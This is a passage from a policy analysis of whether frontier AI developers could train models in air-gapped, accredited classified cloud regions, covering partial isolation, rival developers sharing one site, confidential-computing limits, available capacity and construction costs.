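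The delay from an air gap depends heavily on how much work has to happen inside it. If a share f of a team's work has to happen inside and takes s times as long there, the total time is multiplied by 1 − f + fs. With the official's factor of 12, doing a tenth of the work inside makes the total time 2.1 times as long, while doing a fiftieth inside makes it 1.22 times as long. A better-equipped site might slow work by a factor of only 1.5, but doing all the work there would still make the programme take 50 percent longer. The developer can shorten the delay by improving the tools inside or by keeping more of the work outside, though the second option reduces security somewhat.

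### Isolating only the final run and the weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for know-how than for weights, because know-how is so scattered that protecting it would restrict much more of the daily work. This is a reason to keep much of the work outside the air gap. They give the example of a company that reasonably aims for level 4 protection for its weights but only level 2 for its methods.

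A developer could apply that idea as follows.

| Stage | Where it would happen | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Outside, followed by one-way import | Time for screening |
| Small experiments | Outside | Strong protection for its methods |
| Main run | Inside | Quick fixes |
| Reinforcement learning | Inside, with a stored copy of the web | Unreviewed changes to the tasks |
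| Research on the finished weights | Inside | Easy access for most of the staff |
| Tests on live websites | Outside, on a copy | Isolation for that copy |

Researchers outside the site would still need to see how the run was going. A 1 Mbit/s cap on outgoing data would allow about 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for error rates and samples of the model's answers. If staff checked what left the site, most of the team could follow the run from ordinary offices.

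Deciding what counts as the final run would be harder. Developers often keep improving a model for months after pretraining, so some of the team would have to work at the isolated site permanently. A trial run at a tenth of full size may produce a model worth stealing. The developer would need a threshold above which any model had to move to the isolated site, and would be tempted to set it high.

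Partial isolation is also weaker against sabotage. Code written on internet-connected machines would enter the site regularly, and an attacker who had compromised those machines could hide a flaw in it. Reviewers would have to catch the flaw before signing the code. A rival state could also steal the company's methods from its ordinary offices and train a similar model without approaching the site.

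Even so, the evidence best supports the partial-isolation version of premise 3. Pretraining should be possible behind an air gap, with some delays, and OpenAI's offline world makes RL there plausible if the developer solves the problem of outgoing commands. The case for moving all of a frontier developer's research inside is much weaker, because the likely slowdown is large and no developer has reported trying it. Today's classified regions would need a package library, a stored copy of the web and a suitable cluster before they could host even the final run. Before committing to a site, a developer could train a mid-sized model under the same rules on its own machines and measure the delay.

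## How rival developers could share one accredited site

A developer that accepted the delays of an isolated site would probably want to split the fixed costs, and its most likely partners would be its competitors. Premise 4 is that rival developers could share a site, each confident that neither the other developers nor the host could see its weights or methods.

### How cloud companies separate tenants

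Virtual machines are the usual way to separate customers who share a server. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several simulated ones and gives each a share of the memory and processors. The customers cannot see each other's work as long as the hypervisor has no flaw that lets a program escape its virtual machine. Guo and Tomlinson list such escapes among the threats to shared AI data centres.

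For a higher price, a customer can often rent a dedicated host, a server that runs nobody else's work. An intruder who escapes from a virtual machine there finds no other customer's work on the server, though the server still shares a network and management system with other customers' servers. Each customer also has its own account, with its own users and permissions, and can encrypt its stored data with its own keys. Accounts and keys protect a customer better from other customers than from the provider, because the provider's software checks the permissions and often does the encrypting.

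Classified systems also use compartments and the need-to-know rule to limit what each cleared person may see. Access lists enforce some of these limits, but supervisors have to enforce the rest, and Teixeira's supervisors did not do so.

In a classified region, all the tenants ultimately serve one government. If a flaw exposed one agency's files to another, the people who saw them would have clearances, and the government could order them to delete the files. An official can accept that risk because the government would bear the loss. If rival developers shared a site, a company would bear the loss, so no official could accept on OpenAI's behalf the risk that Anthropic would see its code.

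A rival would probably want a developer's methods more than its weights. An American company caught running a competitor's stolen model would face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, whereas an idea seen in a log file is hard to trace. A foreign intelligence service would want both, and it could reach a careful developer by first breaking into a careless one at the same site. The tenants would therefore need protection from each other even if all of them were honest.

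### Three ways to share

Developers could run in one cluster at the same time, occupy separate halls inside one guarded site, or take turns on a single cluster.

| Arrangement | What an attacker inside one tenant gains | What the tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster at the same time | That tenant's data, and a position on the network that carries the others' training traffic | Switches, storage, management network, firmware, operators and technicians |
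| Separate halls | That tenant's data | Perimeter, guards, power, cooling, suppliers, and perhaps operators and technicians |
| One cluster in turn | That tenant's data, and a chance to leave malicious code for the next tenant | Every chip and server with its firmware, the management network, operators and technicians |

If rival developers used **one cluster at the same time**, they would rarely share a chip, because a frontier run fills whole servers. This would avoid some known leaks. For example, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, cites research on how malicious tenants could reconstruct other customers' prompts from a shared cache, though this is a problem for companies serving finished models.

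The network is harder to share. To save time, machines in a training cluster write directly into each other's memory, bypassing the operating system, which enforces most of the separation between tenants. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) describes the problem on Slingshot, HPE's high-speed network. By default, different tenants' programs on one machine share access to the network hardware. The remedy is to label each tenant's traffic with a number and tie the right to use that number to a setting the tenant's programs can't change.

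*ScaleAcross* (2026) reports a test of similar labels on a training network. Machines could reach others with the same label but not those with a different one. The test included no attacker, so it shows only that the labels work when nobody interferes with them. Someone who took over the switches or the management network could put two tenants under one label.

A hostile tenant could also do damage without reading any data. Guo and Tomlinson mention tenants that slow their neighbours by hogging shared resources, and deliberate attacks on power and cooling.

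Each developer would have its own hall, with its own cluster, storage, switches and management network, and no cable would run between halls. An attacker inside one developer's cluster would then need a person, a shared service or a common supplier to reach another's. Commercial data centres already rent locked rooms to competing businesses, and Amazon dedicated its Rainier campus to training and running Anthropic's models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

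The halls would still share some weak points. An attacker who controlled the cooling system could stop every run on the site. IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that attackers may plant backdoors in cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation, so one bulk order could compromise several halls. Equipment in one hall might also pick up signals from the next hall. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that shielded racks could isolate areas within a site from each other as well as protect the site from outside eavesdroppers.

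**Developers could take turns on one cluster.** This needs the fewest chips, but each developer would inherit machines that a rival had just used. Guo and Tomlinson note that accelerator memory can keep remnants of one tenant's data, which the next tenant could read. The host could clear the memory, and each developer could take its drives away. Firmware is harder to clean, because malicious code there can survive wiping the system and replacing the drives. A foreign intelligence service that had broken into the first developer's systems could leave such code on the machines to attack the second.

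The host would have to compare the firmware on every server, accelerator and network card with a trusted copy. An infected component might report that it was clean, so the check would need to use tamper-resistant hardware. If the inspection took five days after each 90-day run, the cluster would be idle about 5 percent of the time.

Developers would probably be reluctant to take turns using the site. With four developers and 90-day runs, each would wait about nine months for its next turn, while rivals elsewhere kept training. Taking turns could work for an occasional very large run, but it does not suit companies that improve their models all year.

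### A host with interests of its own

Amazon, Microsoft and Google build AI models and also own stakes in competing developers. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian-language article relaying a TechCrunch report, puts their stakes in Anthropic after its stock market listing at 14.7 percent for Amazon and 13.7 percent for Google. The shares carry no votes, and NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer. Siegler's *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) describes large technology companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as hedges on their own AI work.

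Anthropic's listing documents described the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic warned that these companies could favour their own models and that they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

A host can learn about a tenant's training runs without opening any files. If it saw a hall draw 150 megawatts for 90 days, it could estimate how much computing went into the model, a figure developers often keep secret. It would also know when the run started and how often it failed. A host could favour one tenant by giving it newer chips or repairing its machines first, and the others would find this difficult to prove.

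Anthropic trains on Amazon's and Google's infrastructure despite these risks, which is the best available evidence that a developer can accept a rival as its host. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. It would hardly have done so if it expected either company to read its weights, and both hosts would lose a great deal of revenue if they were caught doing so.

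Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon is weaker evidence that a single accredited site would work. Anthropic buys from several providers, so it can move some of its work if one treats it badly, although it would still owe the minimum payments. A developer at the only accredited site would have nowhere comparable to go. Amazon's conflict of interest would also be sharper if it ran a hall for another developer beside Anthropic's, since it would be guarding that developer's secrets while owning about a seventh of Anthropic.

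The simplest remedy is a host that does not sell a frontier model, perhaps a partnership like the one between CoreWeave and Leidos. If the host were a large cloud company, the contract could bar its model-building staff from the site and let an inspector chosen by the tenants read the logs. A government host would have no competing product, but it might want to examine the models itself.

### Encrypted computation as a check on the host

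Confidential computing is meant to stop a dishonest host from reading a developer's data, whereas contracts provide for penalties after the fact. The technology uses a protected area in the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to see into or alter.

1. The processor starts the developer's virtual machine in memory that it encrypts with keys the operator never receives.
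2. The processor and the accelerators measure the software they have loaded and sign the results with keys built into the hardware.
3. A server that the developer controls checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the software it expects.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the key that unlocks the weights.

Steps 2 and 3 are the attestation that the SL5 draft requires of accelerators. If an operator altered the software, the measurement would change and the developer's server would not release the key. At an air-gapped site, this server would have to be inside the perimeter, in a room that the host's staff could not enter alone.

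This protection assumes that the processor and the accelerator work as their makers promise, even when an attacker controls the host machine and can read or change anything outside the protected area. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about large models, makes these assumptions and does not cover denial of service, so a hostile operator could still switch off the run.

Confidential computing therefore moves some of the developer's trust from the host to the chip maker. Nvidia publishes its own models and, according to Sostav, is buying $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, so it is not neutral either. The problem is worse with the chips that Amazon and Google design, both of which Anthropic uses, because the chip maker can also be the host. If an Amazon chip ran in an Amazon data hall, for example, the developer would be relying on Amazon's signature to check Amazon.

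Today's accelerators have other limits, some of which are specific to large training runs:

- **Physical access.** The lack of defences against physical attack in commercial chips matters more at a shared site, because the host's technicians can take the hardware apart. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that Nvidia's H100 left its on-package memory and the links between chips unprotected, and that the next generation would encrypt both. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, studied that newer generation and describe its memory as fenced off by access controls but not encrypted. If they are right, a technician with laboratory equipment might still be able to read it.
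- **The switches.** Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants side by side on one eight-chip server, and each saw only its own two accelerators. But the host's software decides where traffic between accelerators goes, and a tenant has no way to verify that software or its routing tables.
- **Speed within a server.** Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that training on eight accelerators took 10 to 13 percent longer in the tests they treat as typical, because the chips had to encrypt their traffic to each other. In one test with lower-precision arithmetic, it took 24 percent longer. Adding 10 to 13 percent to a 90-day run would take 9 to 12 days.
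- **Speed between servers.** Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the network card and the accelerator, so the data must detour through the processor. Yin and Wang measured the path between processor and accelerator at about 11 gigabytes a second for a single program, down from 55, though running many processes at once recovered part of the loss. Neither team measured training across servers, which is what a frontier run needs.
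- **Debugging.** Confidential mode disables some of the tools that engineers use to time and profile their code, since these could leak protected data. A training team would miss them.

Both sets of measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing, Confidential.ai and Phala, which have little reason to exaggerate its faults. Asad and Grunseid also measured only the performance overhead and assumed the security works. A new industry standard for connecting devices, TDISP, should remove the detour through the processor, but the systems they tested did not yet have the hardware and drivers for it.

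For now, these limits make it impractical to rely on confidential computing to keep a frontier run private from its host. Developers could still use it for smaller jobs at the site. For the main run, attestation would be useful even without full encryption, because it would let a developer check that the host had not changed the firmware since the last inspection.

### One strong site or several weaker ones

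Tenants sharing a site can afford better guards than any of them could alone, but they might all lose their weights in a successful attack. The harm would depend on what the attacker wants.

To use illustrative figures, suppose four developers have separate sites, and a foreign service has a 20 percent chance of breaching each one in a given year. They could instead share a better-guarded site with an 8 percent chance of a breach, but a breach there would expose every hall.

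| Outcome in a year | Four separate sites | One shared site |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets at least one developer's weights | 59% | 8% |
| The attacker gets all four | 0.16% | 8% |

For theft, the first row probably matters more. The leading models have similar abilities, so a state that had stolen one would gain much less from stealing a second. The shared site looks much better on this measure, though the table exaggerates the difference. The separate sites would use similar chips and software, so a flaw in one would often exist in the others. If all four were always breached together, the figures would be 20 percent for the separate sites and 8 percent for the shared one.

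The shared site's 8 percent figure also has to hold against a more determined attack, because an intelligence service that would have spread its budget over four targets could spend all of it on one. IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, so a shared site that was only slightly better guarded could be a worse choice than four ordinary ones.

The second row is the better guide to the risks of sabotage and accidents. A fire, a power failure or a corrupted cooling system could halt all four developers at once, and in a ten-day outage they would lose 40 days of training in total. A rival state that wanted to slow American AI development could target a single building. Two shared sites with two developers each would be a sensible compromise. They would save less money than one site, but an outage at either would stop only half the developers, and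 each site could store encrypted checkpoints for the other.

The tenants would also depend on each other to report break-ins. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. That may have been reasonable for a company in its own building, but the other tenants of a shared site would want to make that judgement themselves. The contract should require each tenant to warn the host and the others within hours, without waiting to learn how serious the breach is.

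### One engineer, two halls

Suppose two rivals, A and B, train in adjacent halls. One of the host's engineers repairs the high-speed network switches. She is the only person on her shift who knows them well, so she has a pass to both halls. She has a clearance and no wish to harm anyone.

Suppose a technician connects her diagnostic laptop to a switch in hall A, and malicious code from A's compromised network infects it. When she later connects the same laptop in hall B, she links two networks that no cable connects, much as an infected thumb drive did with US military networks in 2008. If a foreign service had recruited her, she could do the same on purpose and give it access to both developers.

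Some precautions would cost little. Each hall could keep its own laptops, tools and spare parts, and nothing with memory would move between halls. Each developer could decide who may enter its hall. The site manager could add names only in an emergency, and the additions would appear in a log that everybody can see. Encrypted storage would let the site manager repair a switch without being able to read a checkpoint.

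The SL5 draft would have a second person accompany the host's engineer. Thiergart and colleagues wrote that rule for a single company, however, and at a shared site the second person should work for the tenant. A colleague from the host would help against a bribed engineer but not against a host that wanted to spy. The draft also repeats NIST's advice to rotate such pairs so that they are less likely to collude. The host should rotate them within one hall, since rotating them between halls would give more people access to both.

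The stricter solution is to give each hall its own engineers. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so keeping two on duty takes ten. Two halls with separate crews would therefore need 20 people, while a shared crew would need ten. Switch specialists with clearances are also scarce. The host could reasonably assign routine staff to one hall and let a few specialists serve both under escort.

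An engineer who had seen both developers' equipment would remember roughly how many racks each had, how it had connected them and how often they failed, and a competitor would find that useful. A waiting period before she could work for either company would help a little. But researchers already move between rival laboratories and take far more valuable knowledge with them, so the shared site would add only modestly to what rivals already learn about each other.

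### Where premise 4 holds

Premise 4 is plausible if each developer has its own hall. The technology exists, and developers already trust competitors to host their training. The main additional requirements are separate management networks, escorts employed by the tenants, and a host with no stake in any tenant. The host may be the hardest to arrange, since the companies with the most experience of classified regions are Amazon and Microsoft, which both have stakes in frontier developers.

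The premise is much weaker for rivals who share a cluster, because they would share switches and a management network, and a tenant cannot yet verify how the host has configured either. Existing classified regions are closer to a shared cluster, since IL6 lets the host separate tenants by software alone. A developer moving into one would need at least dedicated machines and its own management network, which the host would probably have to build.

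Separate halls also require a full cluster for each developer. A site for four developers would need about four times the chips and power of a site for one.

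## How much computing power classified regions have and could have

Premise 5 is that cloud companies could make classified regions large enough for several rivals to train models in them at once. Because the companies don't publish the size of their existing classified regions, the evidence consists of construction plans, outside estimates of commercial sites, and some arithmetic.

### What Amazon plans to add

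In November 2025, Amazon announced a $50 billion expansion that would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts (GW) of AI and supercomputing capacity to its government regions. Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity between the classified regions and GovCloud, so the classified share could be most of it or very little.

Construction was due to begin in 2026. TechInformed noted that Amazon gave no timetable for spending the money and promised details of individual sites later. In June 2026, Dave Levy of AWS still described the 1.3 GW as a goal, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*. Amazon appears not to have announced a site or a groundbreaking since then.

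In August, AWS and NVIDIA (2026) announced a smaller plan that is more specific to classified work. They would put 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, on AWS's secure infrastructure for federal and national security work, so that agencies can run AI at IL6 and above. The companies named no sites and gave no separate delivery date, and it is unclear whether these chips would be part of the 1.3 GW or add to it. They also plan to deploy 2 million additional GPUs across all of AWS in 2027 and 2028, twenty times as many.

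### How large commercial sites have become

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks large AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

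Amazon's whole government expansion would therefore be about a quarter larger than New Carlisle is now, and a little over half the planned size of Fairwater. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counts only the power that the computing hardware can draw, and Amazon doesn't say whether its 1.3 GW is measured the same way or covers whole buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a company like Amazon needs about 20 percent more power at peak for cooling and other overheads, so if the 1.3 GW covers whole buildings, the computers would get about 1.1 GW. Epoch AI also expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

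Epoch AI's methods should work on a large classified site too, because an air gap doesn't hide cooling equipment from satellites. Epoch AI names the users of many of the sites it tracks, and no US government agency is among them. This is mild evidence that no existing classified site is close to frontier scale, but Epoch AI could easily have left out the older regions, since it concentrates on facilities that opened in 2024 or later and says it misses some.

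By Epoch AI's measure, the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch counts capacity in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A region planned to match today's largest commercial site could be well behind the largest one by the time it opens.

### What one training run needs

The largest training run with a published estimate is the one for Grok 4, the model that SpaceXAI (then called xAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The time a run takes is

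T = C / (N × P × u)

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 35 percent is a reasonable assumption for u. With 200,000 H100s, the cluster does 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finishes in about 7.1 million seconds, or 83 days.

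OpenAI disclosed that it had about 0.6 GW of capacity at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to 386,000 H100 equivalents. That is about 1.55 kilowatts each, so 200,000 would draw about 310 MW. Newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100 equivalents by July 2026, which is about 0.86 kilowatts each at 946 MW. On chips like those, the Grok 4 run would need about 170 MW.

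Grok 4 is now an old model to compare against, but SpaceXAI's rivals don't publish how much computing they used to train their closed 2026 models, and there seems to be no careful outside estimate. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Scaling up from Grok 4 at that rate gives a rough figure of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations for a run in mid-2026. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives an informal estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a 2026 model that it identifies as probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, which falls between Grok 4 and the trend.

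The trend may not have held. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI put its effort into the later stages of training, where extra computing was bringing better returns. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of. Either growth slowed or developers stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate it. The second seems more likely, given how many chips developers have added since.

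### How many developers the new capacity could serve

The table shows how many developers could train at the same time if each wanted to finish in 83 days. The lower figure in each power range assumes chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, and the higher figure assumes chips as efficient as those in OpenAI's 2024 fleet. The last three columns assume that all, half or a quarter of Amazon's 1.3 GW is both classified and available for training.

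| Operations in the run | H100 equivalents | Power for one run | All | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 200,000 | 170–310 MW | 4–7 | 2–3 | 1 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ (the forum guess) | 520,000 | 450–810 MW | 1–2 | 0–1 | 0 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ (the trend for mid-2026) | 1,000,000 | 860–1,550 MW | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |

Four competing developers could share the site only if they trained models of Grok 4's size and the government left them the entire expansion. A 2026 model may need so much power that the full 1.3 GW would be enough for only one or two developers.

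More developers could train in classified regions at once if each accepted a longer run. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. If each developer took 250 days, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations would need about 330,000 H100 equivalents and 280 to 510 MW. The full 1.3 GW could then serve two to four developers, and a quarter of it could serve one at most. But a developer outside the classified regions with three times the chips would finish the same run in under three months.

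The location of the capacity matters as much as the total. If Amazon split the 1.3 GW evenly among its six government regions, and each region's share evenly among three availability zones, each region would get about 217 MW and each zone about 72 MW. The SL5 draft confines a weight enclave to one building, so a developer following it would have to train within a single zone. With efficient chips, a 72 MW zone would take about 197 days to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The even split is only an illustration, but it would suit the agencies that use these regions now. Amazon would have to decide early if it wanted to put most of the new capacity in one place instead.

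The 100,000 GPUs would be more useful for training if AWS installed them together. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation behind its newest, have about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100. If all 100,000 were Blackwells, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, draw something like 215 MW and complete the Grok 4 run in 66 days. But agencies that want to run finished models would probably prefer the chips in several places.

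Amazon is building the machines for government agencies, and any chips that analysts used to run finished models would not be available to a developer. Even if every chip were available, the entire expansion would be smaller than the roughly 1.9 GW that OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025.

Most of that 1.9 GW would not have to move. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research, and that most of its 2024 research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that isolated only its final run and the finished weights would need only a fraction of its fleet inside the region. This is another reason to prefer partial isolation, since full isolation would need several times the capacity anyone has announced.

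Capacity that opens in 2028 would have to serve that year's models. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents if trends held. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that would take more than 2 GW. Better chips will reduce the figure, but probably not by enough to fit four such runs in 1.3 GW.

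### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave's July 2026 venture with Leidos is the main alternative to the established classified clouds. The companies intend to offer a classified cloud for training models as well as running them, which would suit a frontier developer better than most services in existing regions. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), the companies had not yet signed definitive agreements, and CoreWeave expected deployment to depend on agencies' needs and congressional funding.

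CoreWeave had more than 1 GW of computing power active in the first quarter of 2026 and contracts for more than 3.5 GW. The Next Web expects its classified capacity to be tiny by comparison, because there are few places where a rack of accelerators can legally process classified data. That is a journalist's judgement, but it fits the other evidence. CoreWeave can buy chips much more easily than it can find an accredited room with enough power for them.

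The venture would be more relevant to premise 5 if an agency ordered a cluster of 100 MW or more. For now, it mainly shows that a company without its own classified regions can try to enter the market with a partner that knows the accreditation process.

### Data centres on federal land

The government also owns large areas of guarded land, some with good power connections. In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 of its sites that could support AI data centres, and it went on to select four. One is the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, part of the nuclear weapons complex. NNSA chose the engineering contractor Amentum to build a 1 GW data centre there, with about 2 GW of on-site generation, fuelled first by natural gas and later by nuclear power. A data centre of that size would match today's largest commercial campuses.

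NNSA's listed aims for the project are fast construction, more energy and AI infrastructure, and partnerships with private companies. None of them concerns classified work. The site would still be a sensible place for a secure region because it already has a perimeter and a security force used to guarding nuclear material. Being on government land would not accredit the building or the computers, so a developer would need to get accreditation for both.

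The government is also leasing land directly to frontier developers. Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, reported talks that would let OpenAI lease a campus on a federally owned site in Ohio. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get the government-controlled power there. A release from NVIDIA seems to describe a later stage of the same project. NVIDIA is investing $1.5 billion in the project's developer, SB Energy, and says OpenAI has agreed to contribute to a local community fund.

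The government has something in Ohio that developers badly want, and it could ask for stronger security in exchange. For example, it could make SL5 construction a condition of the lease or reserve one building for a weight enclave. No such condition appears to be public, and the best time to ask for one is before construction.

Government laboratories also run large AI machines. NVIDIA says that Solstice, a supercomputer it is building with Oracle for the Department of Energy at Argonne National Laboratory, will have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. AWS plans the same number for secure government work. Solstice is for scientific research, so it is a precedent for the size of a government cluster but not for classified operation at that size.

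### Why commercial halls are hard to convert

Converting a finished commercial data centre for classified use may not save time. Disconnecting it from the internet is easier than overcoming the other obstacles to accreditation.

The building is the first problem, because ICD 705 treats each duct, pipe and cable that crosses a SCIF's perimeter as a possible way in or out, and a hall that has to remove 300 MW of heat has a great many of them. The rules also cover how the builders work, and require an official to approve a security plan before construction starts. Nobody can supervise the original workers once a commercial hall is finished, so inspectors may have to open walls, or the host may have to build a new secure shell inside the old one.

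The equipment's owner bought and installed it without the checks a classified site would require, and several customers may have used it since. The host would need to check or replace all the firmware, and cleared staff would have to take over from the existing technicians.

Converting only part of a commercial region would not be enough, because a developer renting a few rows of racks there would still depend on the rest of the region's management systems.

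If converting a hall kept 200,000 H100-class chips idle for six months, the downtime alone would cause the developer to lose enough computing power for two training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Microsoft's Iowa supercomputer suggests that conversion is possible. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how much of the conversion work went into the building, so it is hard to know whether the method would scale to hundreds of megawatts. It probably works best for buildings designed to be upgraded later.

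### How long accreditation adds

AWS's Matt Wood said at the re:Invent conference in December that the company's time from signing a lease to having a site ready had fallen from about 30 months to about 12, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*. AWS does about half of the electrical and mechanical work in factories while the buildings go up. Wood was describing AWS data centres in general, and a secure site might have to do less of this work in factories if inspectors had to check each module.

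No agency publishes how much time accreditation typically adds. The known cases range from under three months, for new suppliers installing finished models, to 18 months for Anthropic's facility clearance. If a host started accreditation only when the site was ready, a 12-month project would take 15 to 30 months. A company with existing regions could do much of the paperwork during construction and finish near the lower end.

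If Amazon signed for a site in January 2027, the region would open between about April 2028 and July 2029. At the recent growth rate, the capacity of the largest commercial site would increase by about a third during a three-month accreditation delay and almost sixfold during an 18-month one. The host could compensate by planning a larger site from the start, or by accrediting the first building while it constructs the next.

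### Whether the regions could be large enough

The announced capacity doesn't support premise 5 for several rivals at once. Under favourable assumptions, it could hold a few training runs as large as the largest known in 2025, and perhaps one or two at the 2026 frontier. If only a quarter of the capacity is classified and the chips are spread among regions, it might not hold even one. The existing regions are probably much smaller still.

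Cloud companies could nevertheless build something large enough. According to Epoch AI's data, New Carlisle went from no computing capacity in early May 2025 to about 690,000 H100 equivalents by March 2026. Four developers each doing a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations over 250 days would together need about 1.1 GW, roughly the size of New Carlisle today, if their chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2. To finish in 83 days, they would need about 3.4 GW, one and a half times the planned size of Fairwater.

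Premise 5 is therefore plausible for a new region that is designed for training, ordered soon, and used only for the final runs and the finished weights. Nobody has ordered one. If a customer ordered one in early 2027, the companies would have to size it for the training runs of 2028 or 2029, which could be several times larger than today's.

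## What hardened training capacity would cost and who would pay

Premise 6 is that the cost and delay of building a new region for the training runs of 2028 would be acceptable. Cloud companies say little about what security adds to their costs, so an estimate has to start from the price of an ordinary site and add the cost of each security addition.

### The base price

Amazon's expansion of up to $50 billion for nearly 1.3 GW costs about $38 billion a gigawatt. This is an average across the Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, and GovCloud needs neither an air gap nor SCIF walls, so classified capacity could carry a large security premium that the average doesn't show. If ordinary capacity costs $35 billion a gigawatt, classified capacity costs 25 percent more, and the classified regions get 40 percent of the total, the average is still about $38 billion. If the 1.3 GW covers whole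 buildings and the computers get only 1.1 GW, the price per gigawatt of computing rises to about $45 billion.

Commercial sites cost about the same. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts OpenAI's Abilene site at $32 billion. That is about $39 billion per gigawatt for the 824 MW running there in November, or less if the $32 billion also covers later buildings.

Epoch AI also models the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt site owned by a large US cloud company at $8.5 billion, including the cost of capital, maintenance, staff and tax. Its assumptions about electricity prices and use imply that only about $0.6 billion of that is for electricity. Amazon's $38 billion gives a comparable yearly cost if 60 percent of it buys computing equipment and the rest buys buildings and power infrastructure. At the rates Epoch AI uses to turn capital into yearly costs (24 percent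 for servers, 13 percent for facilities), Amazon's spending comes to about $7.5 billion a year, or $8.1 billion with electricity. Maintenance, staff and tax would bring it close to Epoch AI's total.

Amazon's announced price therefore shows no obvious security premium. Most of the capacity may be going to GovCloud, the premium may be small, or the $50 billion figure may be too imprecise to reveal one.

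### What security adds

**Accredited construction** has the best price data, because contractors regularly build SCIFs for offices. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a 2025 article in the trade magazine Area Development, gives $350 to $1,000 a square foot. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors*, a 2026 guide by the consultancy Plante Moran, gives about $500 for large SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Assuming a one-gigawatt campus has 4 million square feet of secure floor, construction at $500 to $1,000 a square foot would cost $2 billion to $4 billion. The added cost could be lower, because the base price already includes an ordinary building, or higher, because a data hall has far more pipes and ducts to secure than an office.

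The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014, let planners estimate the added cost of a SCIF by multiplying the cost of an ordinary office building by a set of factors. For a large American SCIF that needs shielding and faces the highest threat, the extra construction costs 1.4 times as much as the ordinary building. Security labour during construction, which includes staff who watch the builders, costs another 1.3 times as much. At $161 a square foot, the price of a large headquarters in the Corps's example, the two add $435 a square foot, or $1.7 billion for 4 million square feet at 2012 prices. In the Corps's example of a small, unshielded SCIF, security labour costs $1.7 million, more than the $1.5 million for the extra walls and alarms.

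Even very expensive physical security would not make up most of the cost. McKinsey expects land, materials and site development to account for about 15 percent of investment in AI infrastructure. If security doubled that part, the whole project would cost about 15 percent more.

Shielded racks would add to this cost at SL5, and they have no obvious market price. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power roughly 7,700 racks. Shielding them all would cost about $0.8 billion at $100,000 per enclosure, or $3.8 billion at $500,000, which is a tenth of the base price. The higher figure may be realistic because the enclosures would have to let in power and cooling liquid without letting signals out.

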